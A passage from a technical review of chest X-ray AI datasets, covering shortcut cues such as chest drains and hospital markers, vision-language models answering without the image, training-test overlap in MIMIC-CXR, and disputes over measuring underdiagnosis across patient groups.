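A better test uses equal numbers of four kinds of image: pneumothorax with and without a drain, and no pneumothorax with and without a drain. A model that only detects drains has an AUROC of 0.5 on such a set. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) uses such balanced sets from CheXpert and SIIM-ACR. CheXpert doesn't record drains, so the researchers trained a classifier to find them. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.84 on 60 images, and they kept only the images on which it was most confident.

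Running this test on MIMIC-CXR poses the same difficulty, because the "support devices" label doesn't distinguish chest drains from other devices. Searching the full reports for "chest tube" would probably work better.

The balanced test also requires someone to suspect the drain first. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried to find groups such as images with and without drains automatically, by clustering the network's internal descriptions of the pneumothorax images. Drains appeared in 17% of images in the high-error cluster and 84% in the low-error cluster. The method failed to separate the known subgroups in a set of bone X-rays. Sorting the test images by recorded facts is simpler, but *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that it can't find differences nobody recorded.

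### Changing the image

Researchers can also alter an image and see whether the model's answer changes. *Mask of truth* (2024) covered the lungs in chest X-rays, and models still scored above chance, even for pneumonia, a lung disease. In a parallel test on eye photographs, hiding the optic disc lowered the AUROC to 0.58 or less, which is close to chance.

Some legitimate evidence remains after masking. The heart is still visible, so a model can estimate its size, and the outline of the mask may show the shape of the lungs. Neither heart size nor lung shape explains the pneumonia result very well.

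*RoentMod* (2025) describes the opposite experiment. The researchers used an image generator to add a single abnormality to MIMIC-CXR images that had none, then compared each model's predictions before and after. In every model they tested, adding one abnormality changed the predictions for other abnormalities. Ark+, a large general-purpose X-ray model, was the least affected, but adding a lung mass still raised its predictions for all the other findings.

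A doctor who sees an effusion may also think edema more likely, because heart failure causes both. That inference is reasonable in a diagnosis, but it is a poor reason to report edema that isn't visible. The generator may also have changed more of the image than intended, so the experiment can suggest that a model relies on a shortcut but is less suited to measuring how much.

### Recognizing the hospital

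Hospitals differ in how often their patients have a disease and in how their X-rays look. A model trained on images from two hospitals can therefore learn to recognize the hospital and use its disease rate to guess whether a patient has the disease. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley et al., 2018) demonstrated this with images from the NIH, where 1.2% had a pneumonia label, and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% did.

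Their model had an AUROC of 0.931 on the two hospitals' test images combined, but only 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai and 0.733 on those from the NIH. The combined score is higher because it also counts comparisons between images from different hospitals. Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the pneumonia cases and only 20% of the other images, so ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gives an AUROC of 0.861 without using any signs of pneumonia.

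To isolate the effect, Zech and colleagues drew new training sets of 10,000 patients from each hospital. They varied how common pneumonia was at each, but kept it at 5% overall. They tested the resulting models on new images from the same two hospitals and on images from a third source, in Indiana:

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
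| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the hospital became a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, the model did better on X-rays from the original hospitals and worse on those from Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are uncertain by about 0.09 in either direction, but the rise at the original hospitals is far too large to be due to chance.

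A separate network identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. It often used the metal markers that staff place on the patient to show left and right. Removing the markers wouldn't have made the hospital much harder to identify, because on average about 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify it.

This kind of shortcut can be available even when all the images come from one hospital, as they do in MIMIC-CXR. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department, with no mistakes on 6,254 images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The Boston hospital that supplied MIMIC-CXR may well have similar differences, but the JPG release doesn't include the information needed to check.

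The merged COVID-19 collections of 2020 were an extreme case, because the images of patients with and without the disease came from different sources. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) used a common approach, combining 408 COVID-19 images, mostly from journal articles and websites, with ChestX-ray14 images of patients without the disease. The resulting models lost half of their predictive performance on images from Spain.

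They then checked whether the gap might exist because the Spanish cases were harder to detect. Journals tend to print clear examples, while the Spanish patients had positive laboratory tests and sometimes normal-looking lungs. But the gap remained when they counted only the Spanish patients whose radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They also swapped the left-right markers between images. Adding a marker typical of the COVID-19 source raised the predicted odds of the disease, and the change was larger than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

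A model can also pass a test at another hospital while relying on a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognize a patient's sex and the view of the X-ray in both of the collections they studied. If more men than women have the disease at both hospitals, a model that predicts the disease from sex will do better than chance at both.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

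Rafferty and colleagues trained seven kinds of network on each of four public datasets and tested them on all four. They used only PA images, so that differences in view wouldn't interfere, and the same six categories throughout. These are the AUROCs, averaged over the seven networks:

| Trained on | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | ChestX-ray14 | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | **0.86** | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
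| CheXpert | 0.63 | **0.81** | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.62 | 0.51 | **0.90** | 0.82 |
| PadChest | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.81 | **0.94** |

The average scores are all lower on datasets the networks weren't trained on, although three of the 28 networks did better on PadChest than on their own dataset. Shortcuts could cause the losses, but so could differences in patients or labels. "No Finding" makes up 45% of the labels in the MIMIC-CXR sample, 23% in CheXpert and 75% in PadChest. The "Lung Cancer" category means "lung lesion" in MIMIC-CXR but combines masses and nodules in ChestX-ray14.

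Neither kind of explanation seems enough to explain the worst results. MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert use the same labeler, and a large effusion looks much the same in Boston as at Stanford, yet the models trained on MIMIC-CXR did little better than guessing on CheXpert. The loss was much smaller in the study by Zech and colleagues, where a model trained only on Mount Sinai images fell from 0.802 to 0.717 at the NIH and 0.756 in Indiana.

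The results are also erratic. Two of the networks trained on MIMIC-CXR had almost the same AUROC on MIMIC-CXR itself (0.872 and 0.875), but on PadChest one scored 0.860 and the other 0.485. Rafferty and colleagues conclude that the choice of dataset matters more than the choice of network, which is hard to reconcile with those two PadChest scores. They trained each network only once. PadChest also had only 48 pneumothorax labels in total, so its test set probably has about five, and these determine a sixth of the average AUROC. Some difference in how the files were prepared may have made the results worse. I take the table as good evidence that these models don't transfer reliably, but not as a measure of how much they relied on shortcuts.

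The choice of thresholds is a simpler cause of part of the failure. The team set each model's thresholds using data from the same source as its training images, then kept them for other datasets. One network trained on ChestX-ray14 flagged nearly every image in MIMIC-CXR, with a sensitivity of 99.9% and a specificity of 0.1%. Its AUROC there was 0.664, so it still ranked the images somewhat better than chance. A hospital with some labeled images of its own could choose a better threshold, but this wouldn't raise the AUROC.

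In a second experiment, the team trained a network to identify which dataset an image came from. It recognized every MIMIC-CXR and ChestX-ray14 image, 99.9% of the PadChest images and 89.7% of the CheXpert images. If the team used the JPG release, the network might have recognized the MIMIC-CXR images by their equalized shades alone, which would make the result less alarming than it sounds.

The result shows that a cue exists, but it doesn't show that a disease model uses it. A model trained only on MIMIC-CXR gains nothing from recognizing MIMIC-CXR, because every training image has the same origin. The cue becomes useful when someone merges datasets with different rates of disease, as Zech and colleagues did. Their prevalence experiment and the marker swaps by DeGrave and colleagues are stronger evidence of shortcuts, because both changed the cue and kept everything else as similar as possible.

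### When the cue is real evidence

A chest drain is good evidence that the patient has, or recently had, a pneumothorax. A portable X-ray is a sign that the patient was too ill to stand, and such patients are more likely to have pneumonia. A doctor would use both facts, so marking a model down for using them can seem unfair.

Whether the cue is acceptable depends on what the model is used for. A hospital can reasonably use a model that relies on drains to find old pneumothorax cases in its archive. In the emergency department the same model could do harm, because a patient who has just arrived has no drain, so the model may miss the collapsed lung. Zech and colleagues add that such a cue may work in every hospital, since doctors everywhere treat a pneumothorax with a drain. The model's reliance on drains would therefore show up in a test on untreated patients but not in a test at a new hospital.

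### Answering without the image

Vision-language models take an image and a written question, and reply in words. Some questions are easy to answer from the question alone. If the answer to most test questions of the form "Is there a pleural effusion?" is "yes", a model can score well by always saying yes.

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested this with 2,548 yes-or-no questions about X-rays of 1,608 MIMIC-CXR patients. The questions came from three sources:

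- 452 questions about findings that radiologists had marked with a box on the image. The answer is always yes.
- 1,400 questions based on the software's labels, with 50 positive and 50 negative cases for each of 13 findings, and 100 normal studies.
- 696 questions asking whether a sentence from a report describes the image. In most of them the sentence contained a planted error.

The team kept each question the same but replaced the image with another patient's X-ray that had either the same label for the finding or the opposite one. With perfect labels, a perfect reader would never change a correct answer when the label stayed the same and would always change it when the label was reversed.

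For comparison, they gave the questions without images to MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google. They also tested a simple classifier that saw only the images, built on the image model RAD-DINO. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, is 50% for any model that always gives the same answer:

| Model | Accuracy, all questions | Balanced accuracy, questions that need the image | Correct answers changed, same label | Correct answers changed, opposite label |
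|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO classifier | 72.2% | 66.0% | 17.7% | 59.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 63.4% | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 61.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 57.4% | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| MedGemma-27B, no image | 55.3% | 53.0% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 48.9% | 13.6% | 15.0% |

(The RAD-DINO classifier answered only the questions about findings, so its accuracy covers fewer cases.)

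LLaVA-Med, a medical model, received the images, but every answer it gave was yes. Mistral's answers changed about equally often whether or not the label changed. Both had lower overall accuracy than the model without images, which scored 91.8% on the 452 questions whose correct answer was yes. The other multimodal models used the image, but about half of their correct answers stayed the same when it was replaced by one with the opposite label.

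Wrong labels account for some of those unchanged answers. Two radiologists agreed with the labels on 86% and 82% of a balanced set of 200 questions, so even a good reader wouldn't change every answer. The models scored 50% to 73% on the same set. On another 80 cases, all with the finding present, three radiologists scored 59% to 81% and LLaVA-Med scored 100%. A comparison with radiologists is therefore close to worthless if it includes no negative cases.

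Swapping the image is a stronger test than removing it. When the three multimodal models that use the image were given random noise or a photograph of a cat, every answer they gave to a question about a finding was no, so their accuracy depended on how many of the correct answers were no. Gemma refused to answer most of the questions paired with the cat photograph, often explaining that "there is no chest". The RAD-DINO classifier can't refuse, and it reported the finding for 84% of them.

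Lotfinia and colleagues also blacked out the boxes that radiologists had drawn around the findings. This changed 17.5% to 33.5% of the correct answers given by the three multimodal models that use the image, and 6.3% of those given by the classifier. When two radiologists took the same test, one changed 38% of their correct answers and the other only 13%, presumably because much of the evidence lay outside the box. One of the two also judged that only half of the boxes covered the main site of the finding. A low figure in this test is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores the disease.

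These models are all fairly small and have downloadable weights, so the results may not hold for the strongest commercial models. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) tested several leading models from late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, with 200 questions about images that were never attached. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. When asked to interpret a missing chest X-ray, GPT-5 wrote a normal report with findings and an impression.

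Asadi and colleagues then ran four such models on six standard benchmarks without the images. The models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. Chance accounts for part of this. One benchmark, VQA-RAD, has yes-or-no questions, so a model that scores 80% with the images would keep 63% of that accuracy by guessing at random.

They trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, without the images. ReXVQA has about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays from the ReXGradient-160K collection, not MIMIC-CXR. On the held-out test questions, the model beat every leading model they compared it with, and beat the radiologists by more than 10%. It had learned how this benchmark's questions relate to their answers, which the radiologists had no chance to do. The result shows that a high score on ReXVQA is not evidence that a model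 uses the images, but it is only weak evidence about whether the other models use them.

The usual way to find questions that a model can answer without the image is to tell the model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. This method misses some of them. GPT-5.1 did worse on most kinds of question when told to guess than when given the same question with no mention of the missing image.

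Asadi and colleagues therefore propose deleting every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. On a microscopy benchmark, this left 240 of 1,042 questions, and GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The filter keeps only questions that the models get wrong without the image, so the remaining score probably understates how well the models use images.

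A simpler precaution is to include as many negative cases as positive ones for each finding, as Lotfinia and colleagues did in most of their second group. A model given only the name of the finding then has to give the same answer for both, so its balanced accuracy can't rise above chance.

Doctors also use text. If a question includes the patient's age and a history of heart failure, a model is right to consider edema more likely. In this study, the questions about findings contained nothing about the patient, so there was no medical information to use. In tests that do include a history, a text-only model provides the baseline, and only improvement over that baseline should be credited to the image.

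### Test images the model has already seen

Developers of large image models collect as many X-rays as they can, and MIMIC-CXR is one of the biggest public sources. Another team may later download such a model, make its own random split of MIMIC-CXR and test the model on images from its training data. Splitting by patient doesn't prevent this, because the model was trained before the split was made. New benchmarks can have the same problem if they reuse MIMIC-CXR images. All 2,548 questions in the study by Lotfinia and colleagues concern MIMIC-CXR images, although two of the three sources have other names.

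If the developers publish a list of their training images, checking for overlap with the test set takes little work. A researcher compares the study and patient numbers in the two sets, since training on another X-ray of the same person can also help the model. Sometimes the number of training images is enough for a good guess. RAD-DINO's developers trained it, without labels, on 368,960 of the 377,110 MIMIC-CXR images, according to Lotfinia and colleagues. That leaves 8,150, about as many as the official validation and test sets contain together. The developers therefore seem to have used exactly the official training set, which would make the official test set safe for testing RAD-DINO and almost any other split unsafe. This is why RAD-DINO's training data included nearly all the images in the cohort that Bui and colleagues audited.

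Researchers can use the wrong split even when they try to keep training images out of the test set. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) describes testing only on the "original test split" of MIMIC-CXR to avoid this overlap, but it gives the split's size as 30,359 images, while the official test set has 5,159. If the larger number is right, most of the test images came from the official training or validation sets, which the models may have seen.

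Lotfinia and colleagues also used a different test split. They report that the MedGemma models had trained on MIMIC-CXR images together with their reports. The last stage of the RAD-DINO classifier had trained on 252 of the 452 images with boxes and 289 of the 1,400 in the second group, because two versions of the label list divided the images differently.

Having trained on some of the images seems to have had little effect on the classifier's accuracy. On the images with boxes, it scored 96.4% on those it had trained on and 93.5% on the rest. The multimodal models' scores differed by 9 to 12 points between these two sets, even though the split played no part in their training, so one set is probably harder than the other. On the other group of images, the classifier did worse on those it had trained on (61.9% against 66.9%). MedGemma-1.5-4B had seen the reports but still scored below two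 general models.

This is somewhat reassuring for yes-or-no questions. Report generation is riskier, because a model trained on an image and its report could reproduce parts of the text from memory, a possibility none of these experiments tests.

Outsiders have no list of training data to check for most general models, including the commercial ones. MIMIC-CXR's access rules should keep its images out of data gathered from the open web, but unauthorized copies exist. Asadi and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro answered more questions correctly without images when told the benchmark's name. They suspect that the questions were in its training data, though the name might also just indicate what style of answer is expected. They tested two medical benchmarks, neither specific to chest X-rays.

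Without a list, it is safest to use test data that are newer than the model or unreleased. For ReXVQA, Asadi and colleagues chose a language model that came out about nine months before the benchmark. This is no longer possible with MIMIC-CXR, because its images have been public since 2019 and nearly every current model is newer.

A model can legitimately use information about a patient's past. Radiologists compare a new X-ray with the old ones, and a hospital could reasonably give a model the same images. But the model should then receive the old images as part of its input and be scored on a new X-ray. Stored facts about Boston patients from before 2017 don't help a model with anyone else, just as the lookup table built from hospital records was useless for new patients.

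## Can these data show unequal treatment of patient groups?

MIMIC-CXR can show that a model, with the same threshold for everyone, labels ill patients healthy more often in some groups than in others. Unless the difference is large, it can't show whether the model is worse at recognizing disease in those groups. It also can't show whether doctors missed more disease in them. These comparisons need correct labels and correct records of patients' groups, and the accuracy of both is in doubt.

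### The underdiagnosis study

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained the same kind of network on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 and a combined dataset of all three, which had 707,626 images. They split each dataset at random, keeping each patient's images together, and used a single threshold for all patients, chosen to maximize F1.

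They measured underdiagnosis with the "No Finding" label. If 1,000 X-rays are labeled abnormal and the model classifies 200 of them as clear, the underdiagnosis rate is 20%. This is the false positive rate for "No Finding", which is a confusing name because a "positive" here means a healthy patient. The overdiagnosis rate is the share of X-rays labeled "No Finding" that the model classifies as abnormal.

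On MIMIC-CXR, underdiagnosis was more common among women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20, and people with Medicaid, public insurance for Americans with low incomes. Rates were often even higher for people in two of these groups. On CheXpert, rates were also higher for women and younger patients. On ChestX-ray14, men and people over 80 had the highest rates, but the hospital that supplied those images admits only patients whose illnesses its researchers are studying.

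Groups with more underdiagnosis had less overdiagnosis. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that random errors would raise both rates, so the models must be biased toward predicting "No Finding" for the more underdiagnosed groups in particular.

Some of the same groups do better on a third measure. When a model labeled an X-ray clear, it was wrong less often for women than for men, and less often for younger than for older patients. So although the model was more likely to miss disease in a young woman, a clear result was also more likely to be correct for her. No imperfect model can equalize all three measures across groups when disease is more common in some groups than in others.

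The published margins of error are also too narrow. They were calculated from five training runs of each model, all tested on the same patients, so they leave out the variation due to which patients happened to be in the test set.

### What else could produce the pattern

In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) argue that the experiment can't distinguish a biased model from biased data, though they don't claim that the models are fair. Their reason is that the groups differ in age, in how often they are ill and possibly in how accurate their labels are.

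Differences in disease rates alone can produce a gap between patient groups. In CheXpert, 7% to 9% of women over 40 have the "No Finding" label, depending on race, compared with 14% to 21% of women under 40. In MIMIC-CXR the label is 17 percentage points less common among patients aged 60 and over, according to *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026).

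Suppose that 42% of younger patients and 25% of older ones have clear X-rays, and that a faint shadow is equally common on clear and abnormal images. Seeing the shadow then doesn't change the estimated chance that an X-ray is clear, which stays at 42% for a younger patient and 25% for an older one. A model that labels an X-ray clear when this chance is above 33% will label the younger patient's X-ray clear and the older patient's abnormal. Every ill younger patient with the shadow will count as underdiagnosed and no ill older patient with it will, even though the model reads the shadow equally well in both groups.

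This requires the model to infer the patient's group from the image, which networks can do. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) used a network's internal representations of CheXpert images to predict sex with an AUROC of 0.93, age with 0.82 and race with 0.77.

Label errors can create a gap or hide one. Take three invented groups, each with 700 abnormal X-rays and 300 clear ones. The model calls 80% of the clear X-rays clear, along with 10% of the abnormal ones, except as noted for group C:

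- In group A, all labels are correct.
- In group B, the labeler misreads the reports on 100 clear X-rays and labels them abnormal.
- In group C, doctors overlooked the disease on 100 abnormal X-rays, which therefore have the label "No Finding". The model has learned to overlook it too, and misses 10% of the other 600.

| Group | X-rays labeled abnormal | Of these, model calls clear | Measured underdiagnosis | True underdiagnosis |
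|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 70 | 10% | 10% |
| B | 800 | 150 | 19% | 10% |
| C | 600 | 60 | 10% | 23% |

The model is equally accurate for groups A and B, but it appears to perform much worse for B. It does perform worse for group C, but the test does not detect this.

Bernhardt and colleagues also see a contradiction in the design, because the test labels come from the same source as the training labels. If the test labels are accurate enough to reveal a bias, so are the training labels, and the model can't have learned the bias from them. This is a good argument against the idea that the models learned to repeat doctors' mistakes, but it doesn't rule out a gap that arises from differences in disease rates or from having few patients in a group.

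One of their alternative explanations fits the results poorly. If doctors had overlooked disease in a neglected group, a fair model would correctly flag it, and the labels would count this as an error. Those errors would raise the group's overdiagnosis rate, but Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found lower overdiagnosis rates in the under-served groups.

### The reply

A second critique, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (2022), appeared alongside the first, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues published a reply to both. Their original paper had already discussed several of the same points.

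They argued that a hospital should want equal underdiagnosis rates even if disease rates differ between groups. An ill patient whom the model classifies as healthy may wait longer for a doctor, even if the patient's group is healthier on average.

They accepted that separate thresholds for each patient group could equalize underdiagnosis but saw practical problems. The hospital would have to know each patient's group, thresholds for small groups would be unreliable, and the number of thresholds would multiply with every added characteristic. Equalizing underdiagnosis alone could also leave large gaps in overdiagnosis.

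They also warned that the labeler might make more errors for some groups, and that the reports might already contain doctors' underdiagnosis. In doing so, they conceded much of the objection about labels. The 2021 results show that, at one threshold, these models treat groups differently in a way that could matter in a hospital. Bernhardt and colleagues show that the results don't identify the cause. The cause matters because a new threshold can correct for a difference in disease rates but not for wrong labels.

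### A worse model or a badly placed threshold?

Later papers mostly find that the models rank patients about equally well within each racial group, but that a shared threshold gives different error rates across groups. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* used a threshold meant to give an underdiagnosis rate of 20%. On MIMIC-CXR, the rate was about 25% for Black patients and 17% for Asian patients, while AUROC was similar across groups.

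Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), two of whom had also worked on the 2021 paper, found the same for Black and white patients in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*. A misplaced threshold also moves underdiagnosis and overdiagnosis in opposite directions, a pattern the 2021 paper presented as a sign of selective bias.

Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, repeated the test on MIMIC-CXR using images chosen to reduce label errors. They kept one image per patient, from among those with the most disease labels, and built a test set of 1,757 images with similar numbers from five racial groups. The underdiagnosis gap remained, and AUROC did not differ significantly. But the labels still came from the reports, and with about 35 clear X-rays per group, only a large difference in AUROC would have been detectable.

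The largest test so far is by Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*. They took nine pretrained image networks and fitted a simple classifier to each for 13 findings, which gave 117 models. Each model had one threshold, set to catch 80% of the positive cases in the validation data. They then compared racial groups within each hospital:

| | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
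|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant race difference in AUROC | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Models with a significant race difference in false alarms | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median difference in false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding | 12 | 6 |

A false alarm means reporting a disease that the labels mark as absent, so a model with fewer false alarms can also miss more disease. On MIMIC-CXR, Hispanic patients had the fewest false alarms in 89 models, and white patients had the most in 75. Among patients under 40, the models typically caught 50% of the findings in Hispanic patients and 70% in white patients. This gap is in the same direction as the 2021 results, but the differences in sensitivity between races weren't statistically significant within either hospital.

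The differences in false alarms also appeared with an untrained network whose weights were random. They therefore probably come from the patients, the images or the labels used to fit the classifier, rather than from the networks' earlier training.

Lotfinia and colleagues also used VinDr-CXR, which records sex but not race and takes its labels from the images rather than from reports. On this dataset, false alarm rates differed significantly between men and women in 36 of 90 models, but AUROC did not differ significantly in any. Misread reports in the test set can't explain the difference in false alarms, though the classifiers had learned mostly from report-derived labels.

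The same experiments show how easily a fairness test can go wrong. Lotfinia and colleagues shuffled race at random among the patients, yet 52% of the tests for race differences in false alarms came out significant when every image was treated as independent. Resampling whole patients reduced this to 5%, the rate expected by chance. Pooling the hospitals is also misleading. It made race differences in AUROC significant in 40 models, because all of the Hispanic test patients came from Boston and most of the Asian ones from Stanford.

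### Does the labeler make more mistakes for some groups?

There is good evidence that labeling errors differ by age, but little so far that they differ by race or sex. Zhang and colleagues had a radiologist read 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports that the CheXpert labeler had marked "No Finding", about 200 for each combination of sex and ethnic group. Only 64.1% of the labels were correct, well below the rough estimate of 85% for the whole dataset, which is based on 687 hand-labeled reports. Accuracy didn't differ significantly by sex or ethnicity, but it was lowest for patients over 80 and highest for those aged 18 to 40.

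With 200 reports per combination, each figure has a margin of error of nearly seven percentage points, so moderate differences could have gone unnoticed. The radiologist also reviewed only X-rays labeled clear, whereas the underdiagnosis rate is calculated from those labeled abnormal. Errors like those in group B were therefore outside the review.

*Evaluating the Performance and Bias of Natural Language Processing Tools* (2024) covers both false positives and false negatives. Three radiologists labeled 692 MIMIC-CXR reports, chosen to balance age, sex, race and ethnicity, and a second set of reports from Indiana. The CheXpert labeler agreed with the radiologists on 90.2% of the MIMIC-CXR labels, though blank labels probably inflate this figure. CheXpert and two of the other three programs had their highest error rates for patients over 80, averaging 15.8%. GPT-4, the fourth program, had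 its highest error rate, 8.3%, for patients aged 60 to 80.

Older people tend to have more chest problems, so their reports probably contain more findings for the labeling software to misread. Label errors lower measured AUROC, so a model will look worse on older patients even if it reads their X-rays equally well.

*From Detection to Mitigation* finds that uncertain labels in CheXpert are about equally common in all groups, and concludes that label noise is probably not a major cause of the gaps. The evidence is weak, because a labeler can be wrong without marking anything as uncertain.

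None of these checks can detect disease that the radiologist left out of the report. Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid relying on the reports by comparing the model's "No Finding" predictions with hospital records of in-hospital deaths and length of stay. Among patients with the same predicted chance of a clear X-ray, those whose ethnicity was recorded as "Other" were more likely to die in the hospital and to have long stays. This result is hard to interpret because both outcomes depend on much besides chest disease, and "Other" combines different ethnic groups.

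### Where the group records come from

MIMIC-CXR doesn't include race or insurance. Researchers get them, along with sex and age, by matching its patient numbers to the hospital records in MIMIC-IV. Rafferty and colleagues left MIMIC-CXR out of their comparison of age and sex groups, saying the information was unavailable, but anyone with access to both datasets can get it.

Race and insurance are missing for about 100,000 images, or 27%. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues give two explanations, that the hospital recorded them only for patients admitted to intensive care and that the missing images belong to people seen only in the emergency department. The second seems more likely, since MIMIC-IV also covers patients on ordinary wards. Either way, the data aren't missing at random. Comparisons by race mostly leave out people who were well enough to go home, and if doctors admit some groups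 more readily than others, the remaining patients aren't equally ill across groups.

Missing race data are easy to overlook. *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (2025) lists race as unknown for 28.2% of CheXpert patients, but it gives the MIMIC-CXR patients as 67.6% white, 18.5% Black and 3.2% Asian, with no unknown category. The MIMIC-CXR figures match those in the 2021 paper, which are percentages of the images with a recorded race.

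The hospital records race and insurance at each admission, so one person can have several values for each. Lotfinia and colleagues use the most frequent value. A woman recorded once as Hispanic and twice as "Other" would therefore drop out of their comparison of racial groups.

Even the reported ages differ between papers. By Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues' 2021 figures, 41% of MIMIC-CXR images show patients aged 60 or over, compared with 59% in the *Attribute Neutralizer* paper. The 2021 figures also imply about 26,000 images of people over 80, but *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports 53,935. The 2021 figures use age at first admission, which makes patients look younger than they were when X-rayed, but probably by too little to explain the whole difference. Researchers can still calculate the age at each X-ray from the shifted dates.

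Insurance is a poor stand-in for income because it depends so much on age. People aged 60 or over account for 81% of the images from patients with Medicare, the public insurance mainly for older Americans, compared with 28% for patients with Medicaid and 32% for those with private insurance. Within hospitals, Lotfinia and colleagues found significant differences in false alarms between insurance groups in 116 of the 117 models. When they compared patients of similar age, the differences remained significant in 18 models.

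### Age and sex in the other datasets

Rafferty and colleagues tested one type of network on three datasets, training it separately on each. These are its AUROCs, averaged over their six categories:

| Patients | CheXpert | ChestX-ray14 | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Men | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Under 40 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 40 to 64 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 65 and over | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.82 |

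They conclude that the model does worse on groups with fewer patients in the training data. Their numbers don't fit this well. Women are a slight majority in the PadChest sample, but the model scores lower on them than on men. It also scores much lower on people over 65, who make up 63% of the sample, than on those aged 40 to 64.

Some groups are also tiny. Only 6.3% of the PadChest sample is under 40, which leaves roughly 130 test images. The table gives no margins of error. Lotfinia and colleagues, who resampled patients where they could, found no significant sex differences in AUROC in CheXpert or ChestX-ray14. They found eight in PadChest, seven of them for cardiomegaly, where the models did better on women.

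Differences by age are more consistent. Zhang and colleagues found much lower AUROCs for older patients on MIMIC-CXR, and Lotfinia and colleagues found significant age differences within hospitals in 64 of 117 models. It is unknown how much of the differences comes from harder images and how much from worse labels.

### Which comparisons the data can support

With MIMIC-CXR, a researcher can reasonably compare how often a model, at a stated threshold, disagrees with the radiology reports for men and women or for Black and white patients. The researcher should make the comparison within age bands and resample whole patients. For race, the result applies only to X-rayed patients who were admitted to the Boston hospital.

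The dataset is much weaker for showing that a model ranks all groups equally well. For the Boston patients, the gap in AUROC between the best and worst racial groups typically had to exceed about 0.08 to be statistically significant, and the median gap was 0.06. Lotfinia and colleagues deliberately degraded one group's scores across both hospitals. Their test detected the problem only a quarter of the time when the typical gap was 0.04, and about two thirds of the time when it was 0.08. A finding of no significant difference therefore does not rule out a difference that would matter to patients.

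For most diseases, the data include too few patients from smaller groups to show whether those groups are treated unequally. The Boston test set had 552 Hispanic patients and 325 Asian patients. If pneumothorax is as common among the Hispanic patients as in the dataset overall, about 90 of their 2,180 images show it, and those images come from even fewer people. Native American patients account for only about 800 images in the whole dataset. Groups defined by several traits, such as Hispanic women under 40 with Medicaid, are even smaller.

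To compare a model's accuracy between age groups, researchers need labels that someone has checked separately for each group. To find out whether a model misses more disease in one racial group, they would need labels derived from the images. Distinguishing a true underdiagnosis rate of 10% from one of 15% with reasonable confidence takes about 700 abnormal X-rays per group, each from a different patient.

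Better labels still wouldn't reveal unequal access to X-rays, because MIMIC-CXR contains only people who had one. Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that Black patients in American emergency departments are less likely than white patients to get diagnostic imaging, even after adjustment for other differences.

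## Which repairs have been tried, and do they work?

The most useful repair is probably a small test set that several radiologists have labeled from the images. Relabeling with a language model corrects many labels that came from misread reports, but it can't recover a finding that the radiologist left out of the report. Quality-control software catches some faults in the image files. Good documentation helps people notice problems, though nobody has shown that it leads to better models.

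### Relabeling with a language model

In June 2026, Yamagishi's team tried to clean the labels of CT-RATE, a public collection of chest CT scans with radiology reports. They gave GPT-5.4 the findings and impression sections of 24,434 reports and asked whether each of 18 abnormalities was present. They compared its 439,812 answers with the existing labels, and radiologists reread the reports for a sample of the disagreements.

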